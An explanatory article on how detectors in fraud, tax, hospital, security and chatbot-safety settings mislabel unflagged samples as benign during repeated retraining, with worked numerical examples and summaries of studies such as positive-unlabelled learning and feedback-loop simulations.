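# Treating unflagged samples as benign: label errors, repeated retraining and positive-unlabelled learning

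## How an unflagged sample becomes a benign training label

A detector is a program that searches a stream of samples for one kind. Banks run detectors on card payments to find fraud, antivirus companies on files to find malware, hospitals on patient records to find disease, and chatbot companies on prompts to find requests for harmful help. Most detectors are classifiers, which are statistical models fitted to past samples that each have a label stating what the sample is. Samples of the kind sought, such as fraudulent payments or patients with sepsis, are positives, and all others are benign, or negative.

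Many detectors get a large part of their training labels from an earlier version of the same detector. The samples that version flags become the positives for training the next one. The rest are labelled benign without anyone having looked at them, even though some are not.

### Scores, thresholds and missed positives

A detector gives each sample a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the sample if the score reaches a threshold. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier for chatbot conversations, uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for each category of harm. According to *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the payments company Ant International instead intervenes on the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores, whatever those scores are, because every intervention is a nuisance to legitimate customers.

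A detector's recall at a given threshold is the share of all positives that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign samples that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either one but never reduces them.

The running example is a detector that checks 100,000 samples, of which 1,000 are positive. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%, so it flags 800 of the positives and 495 of the 99,000 benign samples, 1,295 in total. The other 98,705 samples pass unflagged, including 200 missed positives.

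A recall of 80% is optimistic for some industries. For eight weeks in the summer of 2026, Ant used three models to score payments to small and medium-sized merchants without blocking any, then waited to see which turned out bad. Han and colleagues report that the 0.5% of payments the best model scored highest included 29.79% of the bad ones, compared with 7.39% for the older model it was to replace. At that cutoff, both models would miss most bad payments.

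Customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change over time, as *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) points out. Such change is called drift. So every week or month the operator labels the new samples, trains a new detector on them and deploys it. Each cycle is called a retraining round.

### One payment's path round the loop

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a train ticket, and the bank's detector scores the payment 0.83, above its threshold of 0.5. The payment goes into a queue for review. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, an investigator then reviews the transaction and its score, calls the cardholder, labels the payment "fraudulent" or "genuine", and sends the label back to the system. In the next round of training, the payment is a well-founded example of fraud.

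Now suppose the thief buys something less unusual, and the payment scores 0.41 and goes through unflagged. No investigator sees it, no one calls the cardholder, and the label field in the bank's records stays empty. In the next round of training, the training program follows convention and fills the empty field with "genuine". The payment is now an assumed negative, meaning an unflagged sample labelled "benign" without anyone having checked it. The new detector is then trained on the thief's purchase as an example of an honest one.

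No single step here is careless. The detector's output showed only that the payment's score was below 0.5, but the training program labelled the payment benign.

### Three versions of the loop

Loops of this sort differ in who supplies the labels, and the difference matters a good deal for what goes wrong.

In the checked-flag loop, people check what the detector flags and assume that everything else is benign. An older theoretical model, "apple tasting", is similar. A learner on a packing line decides whether to taste each apple. Tasting is the only way to find out whether an apple is bad, but a tasted apple cannot be sold. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) applies this model to card fraud and quality control, where the true class is revealed if and only if the learner flags the item. Unflagged items have no label in that paper's version, whereas the checked-flag loop labels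 them "benign".

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) shows that step in a single pass. The researchers needed harmless prompts to go with their collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. They took prompts from a public log of real conversations, ran each through the language model Mistral, and used OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter, to flag toxic replies. They read the 1,200 prompts that drew flagged replies and found 54 jailbreaks. The final dataset has 19,650 benign prompts, roughly 18,500 of which were labelled benign only because the filter didn't flag the reply. Some of these could be jailbreaks that failed against Mistral or drew a toxic reply that the filter missed. Nobody read the unflagged prompts, so the number of mislabelled jailbreaks is unknown.

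In the self-training loop, investigators don't check the flagged samples. The detector's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, serve as both the positive and the benign labels, and the next version trains on them as if they were correct. Piet and colleagues run their jailbreak detector this way. People label the first month or so of data, and after that the detector labels each new week's prompts and trains on the result. Benign samples that the detector wrongly flagged therefore go into training as positives, an error that investigators would have caught.

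In the late-report loop, the true labels of some unflagged samples arrive later. For example, a cardholder reads a statement and disputes a payment, and the bank forces a refund, called a chargeback. The label then changes from "genuine" to "fraudulent", if the bank has not already trained on it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on monitoring such systems, calls the wait for the true label a "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months or years in clinical settings.

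Han and colleagues took Ant's payments from April and May 2026 and counted the fraud reports received by late October. About 66% of those reports had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. If all 200 missed positives in the running example led to reports at that pace, a bank that retrained after 30 days would still label 69 of them benign, and one that waited 90 days would mislabel 12. But a detector trained only on payments at least three months old has no examples of this month's fraud. Ant's percentages also exclude fraud that no one reports.

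The table shows the labels each loop produces from the same 100,000 samples, assuming human checks and late reports are always right.

| Loop | Labelled positive | of which benign | Labelled benign | of which positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked-flag | 800 | 0 | 99,200 | 200 |
| Self-training | 1,295 | 495 | 98,705 | 200 |
| Late-report, after 30 days | 931 | 0 | 99,069 | 69 |

A payment that the bank has blocked can never produce a chargeback, so late reports cover only the payments it let through. Investigators check only what the detector flagged, so a bank that blocks automatically and skips the investigation has no evidence of whether its flags were correct. This is why Ant spent those eight weeks scoring payments without blocking them.

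In some fields, reports come so late that the lack of one so far is weak evidence that a sample is benign. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) compares the year companies committed fraud with the year regulators announced it, and finds gaps of up to 16 years in one dataset and at least 10 in the other two. It treats a "non-fraud" label as reliable only once it has stood for eight years.

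Even a short delay in identifying fraudsters can produce many wrong labels. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method for finding fraud rings that flagged 466 accounts on one day. Only 81 of them were on a list of known fraudsters, so by that list about five in six flags were false alarms. The investigators then looked up 20 of the other 385 accounts and found that the platform had since deactivated all 20, with case notes pointing to payment fraud. A detector trained that day with unlisted accounts labelled benign would probably have had several hundred fraudsters mislabelled in its training data.

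### Tax inspections, untested patients and a safety classifier

The same substitution occurs in tax inspection. In *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the Greek tax authority's records of 550 energy firms that it had selected for inspection in 2023. Inspectors had established non-compliance at 37. The other 513 are labelled zero, which means either that no inspection took place or that one found nothing. An ordinary classifier would treat all 513 as honest, whereas Bourazas and colleagues treat them as unlabelled. Inspectors had independently returned to two of the six firms that the model ranked highest as candidates for undetected fraud, and had found both non-compliant. This gives the approach some support, though two firms are not many.

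In hospitals, a doctor first decides whether to order a test. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how researchers then use the records to build models of patient risk, labelling tested patients with their results and untested patients as negative. Many models for predicting sepsis rely on definitions of this kind. Chang and colleagues worry most about groups of patients whom doctors test less often than others at equal risk. Such a group will have more missed cases recorded as healthy, so a model may learn that its members are at low risk, and a doctor who trusts the model will test them even less. They present this feedback loop as a risk rather than something they observed.

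GLiGuard, a safety classifier for language models, is a more literal case. It is trained to predict whether a text is safe, which of 14 harm categories it falls under and, for prompts, which jailbreak strategy it uses. Its training data, a public set called WildGuardTrain, had "safe" and "unsafe" labels but none for the finer categories. Zaratiana and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to add those, but only for the unsafe samples. They gave samples labelled safe the harm category "benign" by default, without querying GPT-4.1, and did the same for the jailbreak strategy of safe prompts. Their stated reason was to save the labelling budget for samples where the categories are meaningful.

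The default is right whenever the "safe" label is right, so its accuracy depends on those labels. People did not label much of the set, although Zaratiana and colleagues describe the "safe" labels as human-annotated. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who built the set and describe it in *WildGuard*, had GPT-4 label synthetic prompts and responses, and had people check a sample of 500. GPT-4 and the people checking it agreed 92% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful. For prompts from real users, the team relied on OpenAI's Moderation API, and added 944 such prompts to the set as benign based on its results. The 8% of disagreements will include mistakes in both directions, so we can't tell from that figure how many of the "safe" prompts are harmful. But each harmful prompt labelled "safe" gives GLiGuard three wrong labels instead of one. The flags came from other companies' models and GLiGuard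 was trained on them once, so there is no repeated loop here.

### Why people accept the assumption

Unflagged samples go unchecked mostly because checking is expensive and benign samples are so common. In the running example, investigators check 1,295 flagged samples and find 800 positives, or about one for every 1.6 checks. Checking the unflagged samples would take 98,705 checks to find 200 positives, or one for every 494. No fraud department will assign staff to that when they could be calling cardholders about live alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators can already check only a small set of transactions in time. Chang and colleagues note that having clinicians review the charts in a large patient database can be prohibitively expensive, and Piet and colleagues say they let the detector label its own data because of the cost of human labels.

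An operator could also leave the unflagged samples out of training. This would avoid guessing their labels, but it would usually produce a poor detector. In the running example, the only benign samples left would be the 495 that the old detector mistook for positives, and these are very unrepresentative of ordinary benign samples. Chang and colleagues report that researchers who build hospital models defend labelling untested patients as negative on similar grounds, because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test. A third option is to keep the unflagged samples but treat their labels as unknown, as positive-unlabelled learning does.

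The assumption is also nearly always correct. Of the 98,705 assumed negatives, 98,505 (99.8%) are benign, and few human annotators do as well on difficult tasks. An engineer who inspected a few dozen at random would most likely find no errors. The problem is that the 200 wrong labels are all positives that the old detector missed, and they make up a fifth of all positives.

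## What a classifier learns from one round of such labels

In the checked-flag loop, 200 of the running example's 99,200 benign labels belong to positives. That share follows from two numbers: the old detector's recall, r, and the class prior, π, which is the share of positives in the whole population. Of all samples, the detector finds a share πr and misses a share π(1 − r). Everything except the confirmed positives gets a benign label, so the benign labels make up a share 1 − πr. The share of positives among them is therefore

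π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

With π = 0.01 and r = 0.8, this comes to 0.002 / 0.992, or 0.2%. It can never exceed π. Even if a detector found nothing, 99% of the benign labels would be correct, so their accuracy is a very poor guide to how well the detector works. If recall fell from 80% to 40%, the share of benign labels that are wrong would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, a change that few engineers would notice, while the share of positives missing from the positive labels would rise from 20% to 60%. The contamination becomes obvious only where positives are common. With π = 0.3 and a recall of 80%, 7.9% of the benign labels would be wrong.

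In the self-training loop, false alarms also become positive labels. If f is the false-positive rate, false alarms make up (1 − π)f of all samples, so the benign share of the positive labels is (1 − π)f / (πr + (1 − π)f). In the running example, this share is 38% even though the false-positive rate is only 0.5%, because benign samples outnumber positives by 99 to 1.

These counts do not settle how much harm the wrong labels do. That depends on which positives the old detector missed.

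### What training aims at

Most classifiers learn by minimising a penalty, usually the log loss, which grows as a sample's score moves away from its label. If many samples share the same features x and 30% of them are labelled positive, the score that minimises their average penalty is 0.3. So with enough data, a sufficiently flexible model gives each x a score close to the share of its samples that are labelled positive, which may differ from the share that are actually positive.

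Let η(x) be the true probability that a sample with features x is positive. Let e(x) be the labelling propensity, meaning the probability that a positive with features x ends up labelled positive. If benign samples never get a positive label, a sample has one only when it is positive and the labelling process caught it. Hence

P(labelled positive | x) = e(x) · η(x)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version that allows errors in both directions. If a positive at x loses its label with probability a(x), and a benign sample at x gains a positive label with probability b(x), the target becomes (1 − a(x))η(x) + b(x)(1 − η(x)). Setting b(x) to 0 and a(x) to 1 − e(x) gives the product above.

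Their results require a(x) + b(x) to be below 1 everywhere, so that the labels carry some information about every kind of sample. Where the sum is 1, the target equals b(x) whatever the true probability is, so no number of labels can reveal that probability.

### Positives missed at random

Suppose a clerk at the bank loses one confirmed fraud report in five, regardless of what the payment looked like. Then e(x) is 0.8 for every payment. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this by its standard name, "selected completely at random" (SCAR), and write c for the constant.

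Every score shrinks by the same factor. A payment with a 90% chance of being fraudulent scores 0.72 instead of 0.9, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.48 instead of 0.6. The ranking doesn't change, but the second payment falls below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to c/2, here 0.4, corrects this, because c · η(x) reaches c/2 exactly when η(x) reaches one half. An operator who leaves it at 0.5 flags only payments with at least a 62.5% chance of fraud. If the clerk lost more than half of the reports, no payment could score 0.5, so a perfectly fitted detector would flag nothing.

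A company like Ant, which acts on a fixed share of the highest-scoring payments, needs only the ranking, so none of this would be a problem for it. Other operators need an estimate of c, which the simplest positive-unlabelled methods provide.

In practice, misses are seldom spread evenly across positives. Bekker and Davis point out that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose, so the positives that most resemble benign samples are the most likely to go unlabelled. The ranking can still be correct, because if e(x) rises whenever η(x) rises, their product rises too. A payment with η = 0.9 and e = 0.9 has a target of 0.81, while one with η = 0.5 and e = 0.4 has a target of 0.20. The second payment still ranks below the first, but it has lost a larger share of its score, so dividing both targets by the same constant will not recover both values of η.

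The ranking goes wrong when a kind of positive is clear-cut but seldom caught. A new fraud scheme might have η = 0.9 but e = 0.2, because the old detector had hardly any examples of it. Its target is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A more ambiguous but familiar pattern with η = 0.3 and e = 0.9 has a target of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so it ranks above the new scheme.

### Positives missed below a threshold

A detector's own misses are a more extreme case than any of these. If the new detector uses the same features as the old one and investigators make no mistakes, e(x) is 1 in the flagged region and 0 outside it, so the target is η(x) above the old threshold and 0 below it.

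Even if 40% of purchases like the thief's, which scored 0.41, are fraudulent, all of them are labelled "genuine", so the score that best fits the labels is 0. Lowering the threshold solves the careless clerk problem but does not help here, because the missed frauds and the honest purchases around them all have the same target. More data of the same kind only strengthens the model's prediction of 0. In Menon and colleagues' notation, a(x) is 1 below the threshold, so their assumption fails for exactly the samples the operator wants to learn about.

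The labels are correct for samples above the threshold, so the new detector can learn which of the old flags were false alarms. If it fits its target perfectly and keeps a threshold of 0.5, it flags only a subset of what the old detector flagged, so its false-positive rate can fall but its recall cannot rise. An operator who tests it on labels from the same loop will see only the improvement, because those labels mark every missed positive as benign and letting it through counts as correct.

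The self-training loop does worse because its labels are the old detector's decisions. This makes a(x) + b(x) equal 1 everywhere, and the target is 1 above the old threshold and 0 below it. A flexible model trained on enough such labels reproduces those decisions, including the 495 false alarms.

Hospitals can produce the same sharp cutoff without any software. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that doctors often use a threshold, testing only patients who have the required symptoms. Such sharp rules leave "holes" in the labelled data. The paper's method for correcting the labels estimates each patient's chance of being tested, and Chang and Wiens acknowledge that it cannot learn anything about patients whose chance is zero.

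### Models that cannot copy the old threshold

In practice, models don't fit their labels this exactly. A model may be too simple to represent the old detector's boundary, or its training may favour smooth changes in score over sudden ones. In either case, the model gives similar scores to similar samples on either side of the old threshold, which can make its classifications better or worse.

Suppose 60 of the 100 payments just above the old threshold are fraudulent, as are 55 of the 100 just below it. The 60 frauds above the threshold are labelled as fraud, but the 55 below it are labelled benign. A flexible model learns scores of 0.6 for the first group and 0 for the second. A smooth model that can't separate the two groups learns 0.3 for all 200 payments.

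| Threshold of the new detector | Frauds found by the flexible model | Frauds found by the smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 115 |

With the threshold left at 0.5, the smooth model recovers none of the missed frauds and loses all 60 that the old detector had found. With a lower threshold, it recovers all 55 missed frauds, but the bank has 200 payments to investigate instead of 100. If the bank can investigate only 100 and picks them at random from the 200, it will find 57 or 58 frauds on average, slightly fewer than with the flexible model. So a smoother model helps when missed positives closely resemble found ones and the operator is willing to flag more samples. When the missed positives look more like ordinary benign samples, smoothing pulls their scores towards zero along with those of nearby samples.

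A change of features can have a similar effect. If the old detector relied on a feature that the new one lacks, it will have flagged some payments and passed others that the new detector cannot distinguish from them. For those payments, e(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the labels contain some signal again.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of recovery. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of the positives in one group of people as negative, then trained image classifiers to recognise disease. They compared these with classifiers trained on the correct labels, training ten of each kind for every combination of dataset and group. The effect of the wrong labels depended on how easily a classifier could tell from the images which group a person belonged to. The researchers measured this by AUC, the chance that a random member of one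 group scores higher than a random member of the other. Where the AUC was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The models had learned what the disease looks like from the correctly labelled group and applied it to both. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell, because a model could learn a separate, wrong rule for that group.

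This is encouraging for loops in which the positives a detector misses resemble those it finds. But the researchers removed labels at random within the group, so three quarters of its positives were still correctly labelled. When a detector labels every sample below its threshold benign, no positives in that range are correctly labelled.

Menon and colleagues tested a linear model on label errors that cluster near the boundary between two classes, handwritten zeros and nines. They flipped labels in both directions, most often for the digits closest to the boundary. With 12% of the labels flipped, the model still classified 98.5% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.4% when almost no labels were flipped. With 38% flipped, it classified 74% correctly. The model tolerated the 12% error rate well, but no digit's label had more than an even chance of being wrong, whereas a positive that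 scores below a detector's threshold is certain to get the wrong label.

Using a simple model is not always safe either. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that common methods for training linear models can produce classifiers little better than random guessing, even when every label has the same small chance of being flipped.

### Untested patients labelled healthy

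Hospital records are the best-studied case of labels that miss positives more often in some groups than in others. Chang and colleagues simulated what a model learns when doctors test one group of patients less readily than another.

Each simulated patient had ten features between 0 and 1. A formula combined these into a risk score, and patients who scored above 5 were ill. Half the patients belonged to a low-risk group, with features centred on 0.35, and half to a high-risk group, with features centred on 0.55. Doctors tested everyone whose score was above their group's threshold, plus a random 5% of the rest, and every untested patient got a negative label. Chang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a common type of flexible classifier, on 2,000 patients and tested it on 20,000 others whose true condition they knew. They repeated this 100 times for each pair of thresholds.

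Testing with a threshold of 5 identifies every ill patient, while a threshold of 7 misses nearly all ill patients who score between 5 and 7. The table gives the AUC within each group, in percent, for four combinations. The last column covers how often an ill patient from one group outranks a healthy patient from the other, and how much that rate differs when the groups are swapped.

| Testing thresholds | AUC, low-risk group | AUC, high-risk group | Gap within groups | Gap across groups |
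|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for both groups | 98.3 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 7 for the low-risk group only | 97.4 | 98.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 7 for the high-risk group only | 85.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| 7 for both groups | 95.2 | 97.0 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Undertesting the low-risk group did little damage, even though nearly all of its ill patients were mislabelled. Undertesting the high-risk group did a great deal of damage, partly because most of the ill patients were in that group.

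The only difference between the last two rows is that doctors test all the ill patients in the low-risk group instead of missing most of them. This adds correct labels and no wrong ones, yet the model gets worse for both groups. The product e(x) · η(x) explains why. When doctors test only the low-risk group thoroughly, most ill patients who score just above 5 belong to that group and have a correct label, while most who score nearer 7 belong to the high-risk group and have a wrong label. So between 5 and 7 the labelling propensity falls as the risk rises, and the model learns to rank sicker patients below less sick ones. When doctors undertest both groups equally, the propensity never falls as risk rises, and the ranking stays mostly correct.

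In another set of simulations, the two groups had the same spread of features, but illness depended on the features differently in each. With four of the ten features reversed for the second group, the AUC gap was 13.4 points even when doctors tested every ill patient. The gap was 26.6 points when the second group's testing threshold was 7.

These figures probably understate the problem for a detector that gets no labels below its threshold. Chang and colleagues included the random 5% of tests because the model might otherwise have no signal to learn from. Those tests give the model a few true positives from every region, which checking only flagged samples does not.

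Chang and colleagues also looked for uneven testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Of nine common tests, doctors ordered seven significantly less often for Black patients. Doctors took blood cultures, which are used in definitions of sepsis, in 15.2% of White patients' admissions and 13.0% of Black patients'. For a basic metabolic panel, the figures were 71.3% and 63.7%. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, lower testing rates do not prove that doctors missed more illness, since the two groups may have come in with different complaints.

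Proving that illness was missed requires testing people whom doctors did not test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses laboratory measurements from a study population that includes people with no recorded diagnosis. The researchers trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the measured condition, then used each to select 10% of participants for testing. The first model found 32% of non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, and the second found 89%. The choice of label made no difference among white participants. For anaemia, training on the measured condition raised recall from 12% to 23% among men and from 25% to 43% among people under 55.

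The second model's improvement on diabetes came mostly from selecting more non-white participants, rather than from better identifying who had the disease. It selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first model, and about 3% of those selected had diabetes in both cases. Among non-white participants, neither model did much better than picking people at random. The recorded diagnoses had distorted the comparison between groups. Unrecorded diabetes was nearly four times as common among non-white participants as among white ones (2.6% against 0.7%), but a model trained on the records assigned most of the tests to white participants.

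Uneven diagnosis also makes predicted risks too low. In simulations for *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted. Testing was uneven in the paper's clinical data, where the odds of having a particular urine test within six months were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes as for those without.

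### Misses that depend on features or neighbours

In computer security, labels can miss whole categories of positives because nobody was in a position to observe them. In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) predict which software vulnerabilities will get a working exploit, meaning code an attacker could use to take full advantage of the flaw. They gathered evidence of exploits from twelve sources and labelled vulnerabilities without such evidence as not exploited. Each source misses certain kinds of exploit. The security company Symantec, for instance, had no product for Linux, so its data would not contain Linux exploits.

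To find out how common such blind spots are, Suciu and colleagues tested whether each source's coverage was independent of eight features: six types of vulnerability, and whether the flaw affected Windows or Linux. They rejected independence for at least four of the eight features in every source. This is strong evidence that coverage varies with the features, though some of the variation must arise because attackers find some types of flaw more useful than others.

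They then simulated the worst case. They took one feature at a time, relabelled every exploited vulnerability that had it as "not exploited", trained a neural network on the result, and tested it against the original labels. In the notation above, e(x) is 0 for vulnerabilities with the feature and 1 for the rest. The table shows precision, the share of flagged vulnerabilities that had exploits, at the threshold where the network finds 80% of the exploited vulnerabilities. Precision was 83% with the original labels.

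| Feature with all exploits relabelled | Share of negative labels that are wrong | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 20% | 61% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 58% |
| Memory buffer errors | 14% | 78% |
| Affects Windows | 8% | 80% |
| Affects Linux | 5% | 81% |

Relabelling cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and relabelling memory buffer errors produced the same share of wrong labels overall, but precision fell by 25 points for the first and only 5 for the second. A likely reason is that the two types differed in how often they really had exploits. By Suciu and colleagues' figures, the new labels were wrong for 93% of the cross-site scripting category and 44% of the memory buffer category. Relabelling therefore turned cross-site scripting from a very strong sign of an exploit into an equally strong sign of safety. The memory buffer category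 had never been a very informative feature, and the network could use others instead. Suciu and colleagues suggest that such redundancy among features is why relabelling most of the eight types did little harm.

The result makes the conclusion about thresholds less bleak. The network was flexible and its inputs included the feature that determined the mislabelling, so in principle it could have learned to score the whole category at zero. For most features it evidently did not, because exploited vulnerabilities in the category had much in common with exploited ones outside it. A detector's missed positives are likely to have less in common with the ones it found, because the detector missed them for lack of that resemblance.

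A sample's connections may also affect whether it is missed. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* links Chinese listed companies that share directors or do business with related parties, and reports that regulators announced only 30% of frauds in the year they occurred. The researchers argue that the chance of a fraud staying hidden depends on linked companies as well as the company's own accounts, because connected companies can influence one another and coordinate illegal activity more easily. If so, hidden frauds will cluster, and a model that pools information from linked companies will be trained on groups of fraudulent firms that are all labelled as non-fraudulent.

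The researchers built this dependence into their method, which estimates a separate probability of hidden fraud for each company from its finances and its neighbours, and adjusts the training penalty accordingly. On companies in the main stock market, where frauds stayed hidden longest, this raised the AUC from 0.743 to 0.782. In the two smaller markets, it rose from 0.880 to 0.882 and from 0.850 to 0.868. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the standard errors in the main market are 0.029 and 0.022, so even the largest gain could be largely due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show how much the neighbours contributed, because the researchers did not compare their method with a version that estimated hidden fraud from each company's own finances alone.

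## How missed positives accumulate over repeated retraining

A detector trained on one round of these labels determines which samples get checked in the next. Over many rounds, the number of missed positives can grow, stay the same or shrink, and an operator who looks only at the labels produced by this process will have trouble telling which is happening.

### Twenty groups on a line

An invented example that can be worked out by hand produces all three outcomes. Twenty groups of 100 samples lie on a line, with similar groups next to each other. In each of groups 1 to 10, 90% of samples are positive. Groups 11 to 20 are entirely benign. The first detector flags groups 1 to 8. The labels come from a checked-flag loop, so the share of samples labelled positive is 90% in groups 1 to 8 and 0% in the others. The detector has found 720 of the 900 positives, a recall of 80%.

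The next detector blurs neighbouring groups together by scoring each group as half its own labelled share plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Group 1 has only one neighbour, so its own share also stands in for the missing one. Groups 1 to 7 therefore score 0.9. Group 8 has a benign-labelled neighbour and scores 0.45 + 0.225 + 0 = 0.675. Group 9 gets only a quarter of group 8's 0.9, so it scores 0.225. Groups 10 to 20 score 0. The new detector then flags some samples in a fresh set with the same make-up, and the cycle repeats, each time using only the latest labels.

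| Threshold | Flagged at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 8 rounds | Recall after 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1–8 | 1–7 | 1–6 | 1–5 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1–8 | 1–9 | 1–10 | 1–11 | 1–11 | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.7, group 8 scores just too low, and the detector stops flagging it. Its samples then count as benign, which lowers group 7's score to 0.675 in the next round, and the process repeats until the detector flags nothing. At 0.5, the detector keeps flagging group 8 but not group 9, so it misses the same 180 positives in every round. At 0.2, it also flags group 9. Investigators find that 90% of the group's samples are positive, and these new labels raise group 10 above the threshold in the next round.

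The lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Group 10 in turn raises group 11's score to 0.225, and although investigators find no positives in group 11, it keeps that score for as long as group 10 is next to it. The detector now flags 1,100 samples per round instead of 800, and 200 of them are false alarms instead of 80.

Whether the flagged region grows or shrinks depends on the scores at its edge. The last group inside scores three quarters of its true positive share, and the region shrinks if the threshold is above that score. The first group outside scores one quarter of its true positive share, and the region grows if the threshold is at or below that score. If groups 1 to 10 were only 60% positive, group 8 would score 0.45, and the usual threshold of 0.5 would empty the region. Ambiguous positives are the easiest to lose this way.

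The blurring causes both the losses and the gains, as it did for the smooth model described earlier. A detector that reproduced its labels exactly would flag groups 1 to 8 in every round at all three thresholds. If groups 16 and 17 were also positive, they would always score 0 because they have no flagged neighbours, so no threshold above 0 would flag them.

### What the loop's own labels show

Suppose the operator of the detector with a threshold of 0.5 measures its recall on the labels that the loop has collected. Investigators labelled 720 samples positive, and the detector had flagged all of them, because only flagged samples can get a positive label. Measured recall is therefore 100%, although true recall is 720 out of 900, or 80%.

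Measured recall is also 100% while the detector at 0.7 is collapsing. After five rounds it flags groups 1 to 3 and finds 270 of the 900 positives, but only those 270 have a positive label. An operator who had kept the original labels as a fixed test set would see recall fall to 270 out of 720, or 37.5%. That would reveal the decline, but not the 180 positives that the first detector missed. The number of flags would also fall, from 800 to 300, but an operator could easily mistake that for a drop in fraud.

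An operator who sees a recall of 100% may also raise the threshold, since there seems to be recall to spare. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every round to get 80% recall on the collected labels. Each new detector then flags 80% of the positives that the last one found. True recall falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41%, 33% and 26% over five rounds, while reported recall stays at 80%.

Automatic tuning can also make a system flag fewer cases. In the credit-checking system of *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, and a program proposes rule changes to fix the most frequent errors found. If the system made 20 false alarms and 20 misses, the review would find all 20 false alarms but, on average, only one miss. Most of the proposed changes would therefore reduce flagging. To guard against this, the system adopts a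 change only if it passes a test on a separate pool of cases.

Two research teams have measured the opposite problem, in which false alarms become labels. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a death, so the false alarm becomes a positive label. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't corrupt the label, because the patient is treated but dies anyway, and the record correctly shows a death.

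The simulation used about 31,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a set of Boston hospital records, of whom about 10% died. Adam and colleagues changed the label of every patient the model wrongly predicted would die, retrained the model, and reset its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% on the data collected so far, including the wrong labels. On patients with correct labels, the false-positive rate of a logistic regression kept rising from one update to the next because the threshold was moving down the model's ranking of patients. Its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, stayed level because the ranking itself remained much the same. With random forests, a more flexible method, the AUC fell too, and a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one updated every year.

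Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, studied repeated retraining using more than 500,000 real applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank blocks any application that its detector flags, so nobody learns whether the applicant was honest, and the application goes into the next training set as fraud. The bank eventually learns the true label of the applications it accepts. In each of four rounds of training, Pombal and colleagues set the detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on the collected labels. The share of honest older applicants that the detector blocked rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The bank could not see this increase in its own figures, because they counted every blocked applicant as fraudulent.

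Both experiments suggest that a rise in measured recall after deployment can be a warning sign. Adam and colleagues propose measuring recall on the recorded labels before and after deployment, and testing whether it has risen by more than chance would explain. A real improvement could also raise it, but a sudden jump on the day of deployment more likely means that the model has begun to influence its own labels. In the checked-flag loop, measured recall would jump to 100%.

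### Hospital, income and credit data

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same team, is the fullest study of what speeds up or slows down such loops. Its three tasks are predicting death within 48 hours from the MIMIC-IV records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (49,000 people), and rating credit risk (1,000 people). The models range from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers. In the hospital task, the researchers train each model on patients from 1996 to 1998, then retrain it every year up to 2019 and test it on the following year's patients.

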